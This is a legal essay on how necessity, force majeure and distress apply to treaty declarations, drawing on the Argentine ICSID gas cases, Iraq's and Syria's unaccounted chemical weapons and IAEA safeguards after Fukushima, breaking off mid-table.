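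In the 1990s Argentina privatised its gas industry and promised investors that it would calculate tariffs in US dollars and adjust them for American inflation. By December 2001 unemployment was close to 25 per cent and almost half the population lived in poverty. The government limited cash withdrawals from banks, and dozens of people died in the looting and riots that followed. In January 2002 an Emergency Law ended both the fixed exchange rate between the peso and the dollar and the dollar tariffs.

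American companies with stakes in the gas businesses brought claims under a 1991 investment treaty between Argentina and the United States. Article XI of that treaty allows either state to take measures necessary to maintain public order or protect its essential security interests. Argentina relied on this clause and on necessity under general international law. The claims went to separate tribunals at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body.

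*ICSID Annulment Committee Rules on the Relationship between Customary and Treaty Exceptions* (Kurtz 2007) recounts that the *CMS* tribunal rejected Argentina's defence in May 2005 and awarded the company 133.2 million dollars. In October 2006, the *LG&E* tribunal accepted the defence for a period of almost 17 months. Its reasoning, set out in the decision published by ICSID, differs from the reasoning in *CMS* on nearly every point. The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals rejected the defence in May and September 2007.

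| Point in dispute | *CMS* (2005) | *LG&E* (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the crisis | Severe, but short of total economic and social collapse | A threat to the state's existence, its essential services and its internal peace |
| "Only way" | Argentina had alternatives, such as adopting the dollar as its currency or paying direct subsidies | Only an economy-wide package would do, and it had to deal with utility tariffs |
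| Argentina's contribution | Substantial: the roots lay in an earlier crisis in the 1980s and in government policies of the 1990s | The investors had not proved any |
| The treaty's emergency clause | Subject to the conditions of Article 25 | Sufficient by itself, with Article 25 as support |
| Loss during the emergency | Argentina would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded | The investors bear it |

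The tribunals disagreed over the "only way" requirement largely because they described Argentina's actions differently. The *CMS* tribunal asked whether Argentina could have responded to the crisis without these particular measures, and economists can nearly always suggest an alternative. The *LG&E* tribunal asked whether Argentina needed some general recovery package. It decided that Argentina did and accepted the tariff freeze as part of that package, while admitting that the government could have drafted the package in several ways.

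A tribunal can find almost any breach unavoidable if it describes the breach broadly enough. A state at war must protect its missiles, but that does not mean it must enter a false location on a particular line of a form. The wording of Article 25 favours the narrower description, because it requires the act that breaks the obligation to be the only way to protect the interest.

The *LG&E* tribunal expected the investors to prove that Argentina had helped to cause its own crisis. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a state which pleads an excuse must prove it. The burden of proof would matter a great deal for declarations. If an enemy obtained a state's list of bases through a ministry's carelessness, the evidence would be in the ministry's files, where the other parties would have little chance of finding it.

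*LG&E* is also a weaker precedent for necessity than its outcome suggests. The tribunal based its decision on Article XI and wrote that its analysis of Article 25 did not by itself establish Argentina's defence. A state whose declaration treaty has no emergency clause would have to rely on Article 25 alone, as Hungary relied on the Commission's draft.

Argentina also argued that Article XI was "self-judging", which would have left each government to decide in good faith what its security required. The *LG&E* tribunal disagreed. The United States had begun to treat such clauses as self-judging only in 1992, after it signed this treaty, and had said so explicitly when it changed its policy. A state that wants to make the final decision on when security justifies an incomplete declaration would therefore be wise to have that right written clearly into the treaty.

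### What the annulment committees criticised

Parties cannot appeal these awards. They can ask a committee to annul one, but only for a serious fault, such as a manifest excess of the tribunal's powers or a failure to give reasons.

The committee in *CMS* gave its decision on 25 September 2007. One of its three members was James Crawford, the International Law Commission's former special rapporteur. According to Kurtz, the committee found that the tribunal had made a "manifest error of law" by treating Article XI and Article 25 as if they had the same conditions. An emergency clause can limit what the treaty forbids, so a measure it covers is not a breach and needs no necessity defence. Yet the committee left the tribunal's rejection of Argentina's defence in place. *CMS v. Argentina*, a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, explains that the committee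 found two manifest errors on necessity but had no power to annul the award for them. It annulled only a separate ruling on another clause of the treaty.

Two later committees went further. Johnson's *Awards and Decisions* reports that one annulled the *Sempra* award on 29 June 2010. It found that the tribunal had exceeded its powers by failing to apply Article XI at all. A month later, the other annulled the *Enron* award, partly because of how the tribunal had handled Article 25. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* contrasts these decisions with *CMS*, where the committee indicated that no error of law, however serious, could justify annulment. The later two committees left open the possibility that one could. But a committee that annuls an award does not decide the case afresh, so none of these decisions established that Argentina's plea of necessity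 was sound.

The *Enron* committee's criticism is the most useful for declarations. The tribunal had reasoned that there are always many ways to deal with an economic crisis, and had apparently relied on an economist's report that listed some. The committee objected that this did not settle the legal meaning of "only way", and it identified several questions that the tribunal had skipped:

- Does any conceivable alternative defeat the plea, or only one that would involve no breach, or a less serious one?
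- Does an alternative count if it is much less likely to work?
- Does the tribunal judge the alternatives with hindsight, or on what the government could reasonably have known at the time? Does the government have some latitude if reasonable people could have disagreed?

The committee did not answer these questions because its task was only to review the award. Under the Commission's commentary, reproduced in the United Nations volume, some uncertainty about the future does not rule out a plea of necessity if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the peril. This helps answer the last question, because it supports judging a government by what it could have known on the day it filed.

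### A declaration that could guide an attack

The same questions arise for a state that fears what its own declaration will reveal. Suppose that in February an enemy's missiles hit two bases of the state with 412 launchers, at the exact coordinates given in last year's declaration. The enemy is a party to the treaty and will receive the new declaration on 31 March. The state has meanwhile moved 32 launchers from an exposed base to a new forest site that the enemy has not found.

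This peril is much better established than Hungary's. The enemy is already attacking and has struck places the state declared. The survival of the launchers is plausibly an essential interest. The Commission noted that states have invoked necessity to preserve their existence and to protect civilians, and the *LG&E* tribunal did not limit essential interests to the state's survival.

The plea can cover only information that the enemy does not have. The enemy received the locations of the old bases last year, so leaving them out now would protect little. It does not know about the new site, but if the state had built that site years ago and left it out of earlier declarations, the state would be asking a tribunal to excuse a secret it had created by breaking the treaty. The other parties could then argue that the state had contributed to its own predicament.

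#### Lawful alternatives

Necessity fails if a lawful measure would protect the launchers. The state might declare the forest site and then move the launchers again, or strengthen its air defences. It might ask the other parties to agree to a later deadline, or to let the treaty's secretariat hold the location in confidence. The Danube judgment shows that expense does not justify rejecting any of these measures.

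In some circumstances, none of these would work. The launchers may need months of preparation before they can move, air defences may have failed in February, and the enemy may block any change to the deadline. The secretariat may be unable to promise secrecy because intruders have already copied its files.

A state that has asked for confidential treatment and been refused is in a much better position to plead necessity than one that never asked. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and began leaking oil. After other attempts to stop the leak had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and said that it had bombed the ship only as a last resort. No state protested.

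#### Choosing the smallest breach

Even if no lawful measure is available, the state must limit its breach, because the Commission excluded any conduct beyond what is strictly necessary. The government has several ways to break the rule, and some do much less damage than others.

The declaring state could give a neutral state a sealed record of the location, to be opened when the fighting stops. Unless the treaty allows such a filing, the declaring state would still breach its duty to inform every party. But inspectors could later check the record, and the declaring state could not easily alter it to suit a later story.

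The state could file its declaration late. Delay protects launchers well if they will move again within weeks, because a truthful list of their old positions then reveals little about where they are. It protects a factory or a bunker much less, because its location will not change.

The state could instead file on time, declaring 412 launchers, listing the locations of 380 and stating that it is withholding the other 32 locations for security reasons. The other parties would learn the total and nearly all the locations, and know exactly what was missing.

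International Court of Justice opinions since the Danube case point towards this kind of precision. In 2004 the Court gave an advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. Israel defended the wall on security grounds, but in the passage that the United Nations volume reproduces, the Court was not convinced that building along the chosen route was the only means of protecting Israel's interests. A state that withholds part of an inventory can likewise expect to have to show that each omission was the only means of protecting its interests, so a danger to one forest site would not explain why it left out eleven other bases.

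#### The best case for a false entry

The best argument for falsifying the declaration is that a marked gap would alert the enemy. The enemy believes that the 32 launchers are still at the exposed base. If the declaration states that their location is secret, the enemy will learn that they have moved and begin to search, and satellites may find the forest site within days. A false entry placing them at the old base would give the enemy no reason to look.

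The *Enron* committee's question about effectiveness helps this argument. The committee imagined an unlawful measure that is 90 per cent likely to be 90 per cent effective, and a lawful one that is 50 per cent likely to be 60 per cent effective. If both achieve nothing when they fail, the expected protection is 81 per cent for the unlawful measure and 30 per cent for the lawful one. A tribunal that considered this difference might accept a measure as the "only way" even though a much weaker alternative exists. The state could strengthen its case by giving the true location to a trusted neutral state on the same day, to show that it meant to deceive only the enemy.

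A good answer to this argument is that the state could withhold the locations of all its launchers and declare only the total of 412. This would not reveal that 32 launchers have moved, so it would hide the forest site about as well as the false entry without misleading anybody.

A tribunal would probably regard one deliberately false entry as a more serious breach than a whole page of blanks, although no decision described here settles the point. The state could correctly argue that the false entry affects fewer lines, since all the others would be true. But a plausible false entry, unlike a blank, discourages the other parties from checking, and once they discover the deception, they have reason to doubt every other line.

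A state can therefore plead necessity for a false entry only in a very unusual case, where even a complete refusal to give locations would give the enemy information that could help it destroy the launchers. This might happen if the state had declared everything on time through years of war, so that a sudden refusal would show that it had something new to hide. Even then, the state would need to explain why it could not have begun withholding locations earlier, when a refusal would have revealed less.

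#### The other parties' interest in verification

Even if a breach is the only way to protect the launchers, it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other parties. The cases give little guidance on this condition. The Court did not reach it in the Danube case. The *LG&E* tribunal said that the interest sacrificed must be less important than the one preserved, but applied this to Argentina's measures in a single sentence. Under the Commission's commentary, the interest the state is protecting must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment.

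For a neighbour that stays out of the war, the total number of launchers probably matters more than their coordinates. The neighbour may be deciding how many of its own missiles to keep, which depends on whether the state has 412 launchers or 600. It can still make that decision if the state withholds some locations for a few months, but a false total could lead it to disarm too far. It would also have a strong objection if the state withheld locations for years, because inspectors cannot check the total without knowing where the launchers are.

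The attacker's interest deserves less weight. A state that is using declared coordinates to aim its missiles can hardly complain about losing an essential means of verification. The plea for withholding locations is strongest when the attacker is the only other party to the treaty. Even then, the attacker may have a legitimate interest in knowing the total number of launchers, particularly if both sides expect the limits on launchers to remain in force after the war.

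#### The treaty's own security clause

A tribunal would probably begin with any security clause in the declaration treaty, as the *CMS* committee thought the tribunal in that case should have begun with Article XI. If the clause allows a state to withhold locations during an armed conflict, a state that stays within its terms commits no breach and does not need to plead necessity. If the clause allows confidential filing, a state that ignored this lawful alternative would find it very hard to meet the "only way" condition.

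It is less clear whether a state that goes beyond the clause can also plead necessity. The *LG&E* tribunal thought an emergency clause showed that the parties accepted such a plea. In its opinion on the wall, the International Court of Justice questioned whether a state could invoke the general excuse when some of the treaties at issue already had their own provisions for emergencies, but it left the question open. The Court's doubt seems stronger for a detailed clause than for a vague one. For example, if the parties agreed that a state may withhold locations for 90 days, the state should not easily be able to rely on necessity to withhold them for a year.

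The state cannot extend the emergency by its own decree either. Argentina had prolonged its Emergency Law several times, and the law was still in force when the *LG&E* tribunal ruled. The tribunal nevertheless judged from events that the emergency had ended on 26 April 2003, a date it linked to the election of President Néstor Kirchner. Argentina's obligations revived the next day. In the launcher case, the state would have to declare the forest site once the fighting had stopped or the launchers had moved, even if its parliament had just renewed the state of emergency.

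## Iraq and Syria: weapons said to be destroyed or lost

States usually argue about missing weapons before inspectors and political bodies, and rarely in court. No tribunal has ruled on Iraq's and Syria's claims that chemical weapons and evidence had been destroyed or were out of reach. But inspectors recorded the quantities, dates and explanations in enough detail to apply the three excuses to those claims.

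### Iraq's secret destruction in 1991

On 3 April 1991, after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 687, which required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles "under international supervision". Although this duty came from the Council and not from a negotiated treaty, the Articles on State Responsibility cover international obligations of any origin. A UN commission called UNSCOM inspected Iraq until December 1998, and its successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002.

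UNMOVIC's working document *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) sets out Iraq's account of 1991. Iraqi officials said they had kept some weapons for about two months after the resolution because Iraq's existence was at stake. In early July, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of military industry, ordered their destruction. Iraq destroyed bombs, warheads, missiles and bulk chemical and biological agents that summer without supervision. It later said it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM", and had not meant to mislead anyone.

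The reason for the two-month delay resembles a plea of necessity, but a weak one. The Council had demanded unconditional acceptance, which makes such a plea hard to sustain, and Iraq had helped create the danger by invading its neighbour.

Iraq also hid its biological weapons programme and disguised the main factory as a civilian plant. It admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agents on a large scale, but still denied having made weapons. Kamal defected to Jordan that August. Iraq blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of records from his chicken farm, and made new declarations in 1996 and 1997.

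Iraq said it had destroyed most of its other records, so inspectors had to work out what had existed, how much of it Iraq had blown up, and when. By March 2003 UNMOVIC had grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters, each with a list of steps Iraq could take. Its findings on five kinds of item show how much the evidence varied.

| Item | Iraq's account | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
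| About 15,500 empty artillery shells bought for chemical use | Iraq converted them to ordinary explosive shells in 1992–93 | About 1,800 at one depot, which satisfied UNSCOM |
| Three aircraft fuel tanks adapted to spray biological agents | Iraq destroyed them in summer 1991 | The remains of all three |
| R-400 aerial bombs | Iraq burned, blew up or melted down those that survived the war | At least 300 to 350 unaccounted for |
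| Some 450 mustard gas bombs | An accidental fire destroyed them | No credible evidence to verify the loss |
| Chemical bombs used in the war with Iran | Records from three air bases perished after the bases were occupied in 1991 | An Air Force document showing 6,526 fewer bombs used than Iraq had declared |

The inspectors could accept incomplete proof. UNSCOM saw only about 12 per cent of the converted shells and did not pursue the matter further. The R-400 bombs were harder to verify. By early March 2003 Iraq had dug up eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments at a firing range. The base plates of the biological version looked the same as those of the chemical version, and perhaps those of an ordinary imported bomb, so counting them could not establish how many biological bombs Iraq had destroyed. Iraq had also changed its total from 1,200 to 1,550, and a photograph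 showed biological bombs at an air base in October 1991, although by Iraq's account it had destroyed them all before then.

### The 550 mustard shells

The inspectors were particularly concerned about some 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, a blistering agent. Iraq had filled about 70,000 shells of the same calibre with chemical agents, mainly mustard. It declared it had fired more than 54,000 between 1984 and 1988, and that 13,500 remained before the 1991 war. UNMOVIC had recently confirmed that mustard in such shells was still highly pure after more than 12 years, so any missing shells might still work.

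Iraq gave several explanations for the 550 missing shells. The Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* includes them among the munitions that Iraq declared destroyed during the 1991 war, with no matching figure from UNSCOM. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission said instead that the latest declaration had relied on approximations. If so, some or all of the missing shells might never have existed. An error of 1 per cent in the number fired during the war with Iran would produce a gap of about 540 shells.

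The United Nations (2004) recorded that UNSCOM found 14 of the missing mustard shells in 1997, abandoned at a former ammunition depot. Iraq destroyed them under supervision in 2003. Their discovery is consistent with both careless storage and concealment.

To settle the remaining issues, UNMOVIC (2003) asked for documents, physical evidence or testimony from people who had taken part. UNSCOM had already asked Iraq's main foreign suppliers for their sales figures and received nothing useful. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before its inspectors left on 18 March 2003, but the list of unresolved issues did not get shorter. The United States and Britain, which argued that Iraq still had banned weapons, invaded two days later.

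The invading states then sent their own investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, whose findings appeared in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). The group concluded that Iraq's capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991", although Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended. The group could not explain the 550 shells. Witnesses gave inconsistent accounts, and investigators could not confirm one official's claim that Iraq had kept the shells for future use.

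Iraq's claim that nothing remained was still wrong in detail. A declassified American assessment on the website The Black Vault counts at least 501 chemical munitions from before the 1991 war that coalition forces had recovered since May 2004. Most were rocket warheads, and many contained the nerve agent sarin. The count does not show whether Iraqi officials had hidden these munitions or lost track of them.

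### Why force majeure would not have helped Iraq

Iraq mainly claimed that the weapons no longer existed, a factual claim that needed no excuse if true. Force majeure could at most have excused Iraq for being unable to document their destruction.

It would have failed even for that, because Iraq had caused the impossibility itself. Kamal gave his order about three months after resolution 687, when Iraq knew that inspectors would want an account of its weapons. If inspectors had watched the destruction, as the resolution required, they would have made the record that Iraq later lacked. The loss was therefore within Iraq's control and easy to foresee.

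Iraq could not avoid responsibility by blaming Kamal either. Under Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

A state that throws away old records in good faith, years before it accepts any duty to declare, is in a better position than Iraq, which destroyed its evidence after the duty had begun. For example, an army might routinely discard its firing logs after ten years, and a later treaty might require it to account for every shell. Discarding the logs contributed to the gap, but nobody could have known at the time that inspectors would need them.

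Iraq's strongest case for force majeure concerned the missing air base records. If outsiders occupied the bases and the records were lost, Iraq did not choose to lose them. But the occupation happened during the conflict and upheaval after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so the other side could still argue that Iraq had substantially contributed to the loss. Even a successful plea would cover only the bombs at those three bases.

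Force majeure also would not have covered weapons that Iraq had overlooked. In January 2003 UNMOVIC found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads in a storehouse, and Iraq said they had been forgotten there since 1991. Iraq may have been telling the truth, but nothing had made it impossible to search the storehouse. UNMOVIC observed that the discovery suggested there was no complete and accurate inventory.

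### Proof when the evidence is gone

The Security Council's demands placed an unusually heavy burden on Iraq. UNMOVIC held that Iraq had to declare its weapons and supply evidence that inspectors could verify, so each gap counted against Iraq. If Iraq had destroyed the 550 shells without keeping a record, it might never have been able to prove it. UNMOVIC recognised this problem and suggested that continued monitoring might provide some confidence where no satisfactory answer was available.

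Under an ordinary declaration treaty, a party that accused Iraq of hiding the shells would first have to prove that they existed. That could be just as difficult, because the declaring state controls the territory, the staff and any remaining documents. The International Court of Justice faced a similar difficulty in its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 9 April 1949, which concerned mines in Albanian waters.

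Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and Albania denied knowing about them. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof. But such control often prevents the injured state from obtaining direct proof, so that state may make "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences must leave "no room for reasonable doubt", and they carry special weight when several connected facts lead logically to a single conclusion.

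The Court found such a connection. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel before the explosions. Afterwards it neither protested the mining of its waters nor held the inquiry one would expect from a government taken by surprise. Court-appointed experts visited the area and concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. The Court therefore decided that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships.

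The same method would not have established in early 2003 that Iraq still had the 550 shells, because the facts did not lead to a single conclusion. The shells were durable, Iraq kept changing its explanation, and it had lied about its biological programme. These facts were suspicious, but they were also consistent with the shells having been lost in the war, destroyed in secret or miscounted.

When UNSCOM tested R-400 bombs in 1997, it found botulinum toxin in one, although Iraq had never declared filling that type of bomb with it. This physical evidence showed that Iraq's declaration about past production was false, but not that Iraq still had such bombs six years later.

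A court could hold Iraq's destruction of records against it, but *Corfu Channel* is a reason for some caution. Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal that differed from those supported by the ships' conduct. Destroying evidence is more serious than withholding it, and a tribunal might reasonably discount Iraq's unsupported explanations. But it would need some positive evidence of weapons to find that Iraq still held them.

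### The Muthanna site in 2014

Iraq had a much stronger case for force majeure in its next difficulty with chemical weapons. By 2009 it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In March that year Iraq declared that two bunkers at Muthanna, north of Baghdad, held remnants of Saddam's programme.

According to the OPCW statement in Iraq Business News' *Iraq congratulated on Complete Destruction of Chemical Weapons*, Iraq could not immediately make a detailed inventory because conditions inside the bunkers were hazardous. Iraq therefore declared where the remnants were before anyone had counted them. Distress fits the missing inventory better than force majeure because entering the bunkers would have endangered staff, but it applies only until a properly equipped team could go in safely.

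Iraq planned to begin destroying the remnants at the end of 2014. On the night of 11 June, during the advance of the jihadist group ISIS, armed men entered the site, detained the guards and took their weapons. The project's managers watched on surveillance cameras as the intruders looted equipment and then disabled the cameras.

On 30 June Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Mohamed Ali Alhakim, wrote to the Secretary-General. He asked UN members to "understand the current inability of Iraq" to fulfil its obligations to destroy chemical weapons (The Washington Times, 2014). He also promised that Iraq would resume its work once security improved and it had regained control of the site (Russian text of the letter, *Письмо Постоянного представителя Ирака при Организации Объединенных Наций*, 2014). In July Iraq's representative at the OPCW told the other members that the inability "does not originate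 from a lack of willingness" (Al-Ali, *Statement of the Republic of Iraq*, 2014).

The letter and the statement contained nearly everything that a plea of force majeure needs, although neither used the term. In them, Iraq identified the event, its date, the obligation affected and the reason it could not perform that obligation, and accepted that the obligation would continue. After years of insurgency, Iraq could hardly have called the attack unforeseeable, but it could have pleaded an irresistible force.

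The reaction was mild. American officials had already said in June that they did not believe the site held chemical material of military value. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Iraq continued to consult the OPCW about verification and possible destruction based on its existing plan.

By November the Iraqi army had retaken Muthanna. Iraq (2014) told the OPCW that the attackers had looted and damaged the destruction facilities but had not penetrated the two bunkers. Iraq gave this assurance while engineers were still clearing hundreds of explosive devices and a technical team was still assessing the damage. It promised a detailed report later.

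The impossibility continued for a time after Iraq recovered the site, because Iraq still had to clear the explosives and rebuild the facilities before anyone could work there safely. Destruction began only in 2017, more than two years after the recovery, a delay the OPCW attributed to the continuing security situation. A tribunal would have wanted to know how much of the delay resulted from insecurity and how much from slow rebuilding or a shortage of money, neither of which force majeure excuses.

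Diplomat Magazine's *Iraq completed Destruction of Chemical Weapons Remnants* (2018) carries the OPCW's announcement of 13 March 2018, in which its Director-General congratulated Iraq on destroying the remnants. The OPCW had also confirmed the destruction of four former production facilities. The OPCW never had to rule on an excuse, because Iraq had reported the problem promptly and eventually met its obligations.

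### The Douma cylinders

Syria's 2021 report of the loss of two chlorine cylinders was much less convincing. The yellow cylinders, found in Douma, near Damascus, were important evidence about an attack there on 7 April 2018 that killed more than 40 people. OPCW inspectors examined them in November 2020 and had instructions to take them to The Hague, but Syria said they could not leave its territory.

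On 9 July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an attack on a military facility on 8 June had destroyed the two cylinders, and it blamed Israeli missiles. Masterson and Quinn's *Chlorine Cylinders Destroyed by Air Strike in Syria* (2021) reported that Israel denied involvement. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021) noted that the cylinders had been at another declared site, about 60 kilometres away, the previous November. The OPCW had told Syria not to open, move or alter them without its written consent, and Syria did not disclose the move until it reported their destruction.

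The OPCW replied on 15 July, asking for information about the move and any remains. It had received no answer by 22 September, when it published *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2021).

An air strike by another state can be an irresistible force. If the strike destroyed the cylinders, Syria could not produce them afterwards. But Syria had already moved them without consent and said nothing about the move, so the strike could not excuse those acts. Syria may also have contributed to the loss by moving the cylinders to a place that came under attack.

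Security Council resolution 2118 of 2013 required Syria to cooperate fully with the OPCW and to comply with its relevant recommendations, so Syria would have had a weak argument that the OPCW's request created no obligation. A better defence would have been that the first site had become dangerous and that Syria moved the cylinders to protect them. Syria would then have needed to explain the danger and why nobody could notify the OPCW before the strike.

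Syria argued that it had already met its obligations, because the inspectors had recorded the cylinders' contents, dimensions, metal density and other properties in November 2020. The argument has some practical force, because the cylinders' reported destruction did not prevent a conclusion about the attack. In January 2023 the OPCW (2023) found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. But the inspectors might have wanted the cylinders to repeat a test or answer a challenge to their findings, and the earlier examination did not entitle Syria to move the evidence.

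Syria also had to prove that the cylinders were at the site when it was hit. Al-Bab's *Did Israeli bombing destroy evidence of chemical weapons in Syria?* reports satellite images that show damage there between 6 and 9 June 2021. The images support the claim that something struck the site, but they cannot show what was inside. The OPCW requested evidence that could have helped, such as transport records, photographs from before the strike or identifiable pieces of metal.

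### What Syria had not declared

The dispute over the cylinders was part of a larger dispute about Syria's declaration. When Syria joined the Convention in 2013, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). Other states destroyed the chemicals Syria handed over, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared. But the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete, and in 2021 Masterson and Quinn counted 19 unresolved issues.

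In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve these issues. Syria completed none of the required measures, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights under the Convention. They could act on Syria's failure to answer without proving where any hidden weapon was.

The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor opened sites and archives to the OPCW. In May 2026 inspectors reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several locations. Syria's mission to the OPCW reported 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Fenix Insight. The finds included rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack that killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus.

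Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, calls the 2013 declaration "a deliberate fraud". Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Britain also spoke of deliberate deception in the Security Council on 4 June. Russia objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly. The number and variety of the finds make an honest oversight unlikely, although officials might have lost track of individual weapons during the civil war.

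For years, inspectors in both Iraq and Syria could not verify the government's claim that it had nothing more to declare. Iraq turned out to have lost most of its capability in 1991, whereas Syria had kept undeclared weapons. Inspectors could not have distinguished the two cases from an incomplete record alone.

The physical evidence against Syria's current declaration, however, was stronger than it had been in the case of the missing Iraqi shells. In November 2018 inspectors detected a controlled chemical at a Syrian research centre, and by July 2021 Syria had still not explained it adequately. The OPCW also insisted that Syria declare chemical agents made or loaded into weapons at a facility that Syria said had never been used for either purpose. A tribunal following *Corfu Channel* could give such contradictions more weight than missing paperwork, though they would not show how many bombs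 Syria still had or where they were.

The new Syrian government may not know what happened to all the weapons. It cannot easily plead force majeure for that ignorance, because Syria is still the same state in law, and the former government's concealment counts as Syria's own conduct. This is harsh on officials who inherited the problem, but they can still file a partial declaration and correct it as they learn more.

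The new government has largely taken this course. By June 2026 it had facilitated 32 OPCW visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) put the total at around 100,000 documents by October. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in June that Syria still had to formally declare the newly found weapons and destroy them under OPCW verification, even though inspectors had been present when they were found.

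In September, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the OPCW had confirmed Syria's destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. The OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation in November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency. France had warned in June that the discoveries were only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme, so Syria may have to amend its declaration again.

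## Fukushima and Ukraine: nuclear material that could not be counted

Iraq and Syria had both hidden weapons before they reported losses, so inspectors had good reason to doubt them. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had long been checking the nuclear material that Japan and Ukraine declared. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, inspectors could no longer reach part of it. Both states report their nuclear material to the IAEA under treaties called safeguards agreements, which have their own rules on loss.

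### How nuclear accounts record a loss

Safeguards agreements of this kind follow a model that the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153. A state first reports all the nuclear material it holds. It then reports each change within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened or came to light. Staff also take physical inventories, counting or measuring the material present, and the state reports the result within 30 days of each one.

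Suppose a store held 1,000 kilograms of uranium at its last inventory, then received 200 and shipped out 150. Its books should show 1,050 kilograms. If staff find only 1,046, the state must report the other 4 as "material unaccounted for". If staff know that a leak has carried 20 kilograms into the sea, the state reports an "accidental loss", meaning an irretrievable and inadvertent loss in an operational accident, lowering the book total to 1,030 kilograms. The state must explain the entry in a note, and the plant's records must describe how staff investigated the cause and size of the loss. A separate entry, "retained waste", covers material from an accident that is still in storage but cannot be recovered for now.

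Under paragraph 68 of the model, a state must also send a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident, such as a serious accident, leads it to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more than an agreed amount of material. It must also report if the containment changes unexpectedly, so that someone could remove material without permission. The state does not have to count the material first. In the United States, the eCFR's *§ 75.36 Special reports* requires operators to telephone the nuclear regulator immediately about such a loss.

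A special report is like the letter a state with burned registers could send to explain why its figure is unknown, except that the treaty requires the report. A tribunal might find that paragraph 68 implicitly rules out a plea of necessity, since its drafters wrote it for unusual incidents. Ukraine sent its first special report within a day of losing a site, whereas the IAEA (2026) has had to ask Iran for one on its enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025.

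The model allows more room for mistakes. A state bases its accounting reports on the data available on the reporting date, and may correct them later if it finds an error or obtains a better measurement. An official who relies in good faith on the best available figure has therefore probably complied, and needs no excuse. In the launcher example, the same official would have been in breach, because the treaty required the number itself. The rule does not help an official who knows that the figure is false, because that official is ignoring better data.

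The model also covers cases in which inspectors lose access. If a state concludes that unusual circumstances require extended limits on access, it and the IAEA must promptly make arrangements that let the IAEA do its job within those limits. The IAEA's Director General must report each arrangement to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency.

A state also cannot write off material on its own authority. Safeguards on lost material end only when the IAEA determines that it has been consumed, diluted beyond use or become "practicably irrecoverable". If the state thinks that recovery is impractical for now, it must consult with the IAEA about what safeguards to apply.

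### The melted cores at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three of its six reactors lost their cooling and partly melted, and an explosion damaged the building of a fourth. The plant held 14,633 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) that day, according to *Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Murray, Persin and colleagues, 2021).

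The IAEA's cameras at Fukushima stopped when the power failed, and inspectors could not reach the seals on the reactor cores, so the agency lost continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of where the material was. It opened an "anomaly" for every facility on the site. The IAEA uses this procedure when conditions prevent it from concluding that nobody has diverted material. To close an anomaly, inspectors must verify the material again. Until they could return, the IAEA studied satellite images and carried out extra inspections elsewhere in Japan.

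Inspectors first returned in October 2011. They replaced cameras and seals in the least damaged facilities and measured radiation around the site. The measurements confirmed that radiation kept people out of parts of the other facilities. If Japan had needed to plead force majeure, this would have been very strong evidence, because it came from the organisation entitled to verify the material.

The figures in Murray and colleagues' account show how unevenly the disaster affected the count:

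| Location of the fuel | Assemblies in March 2011 | Position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
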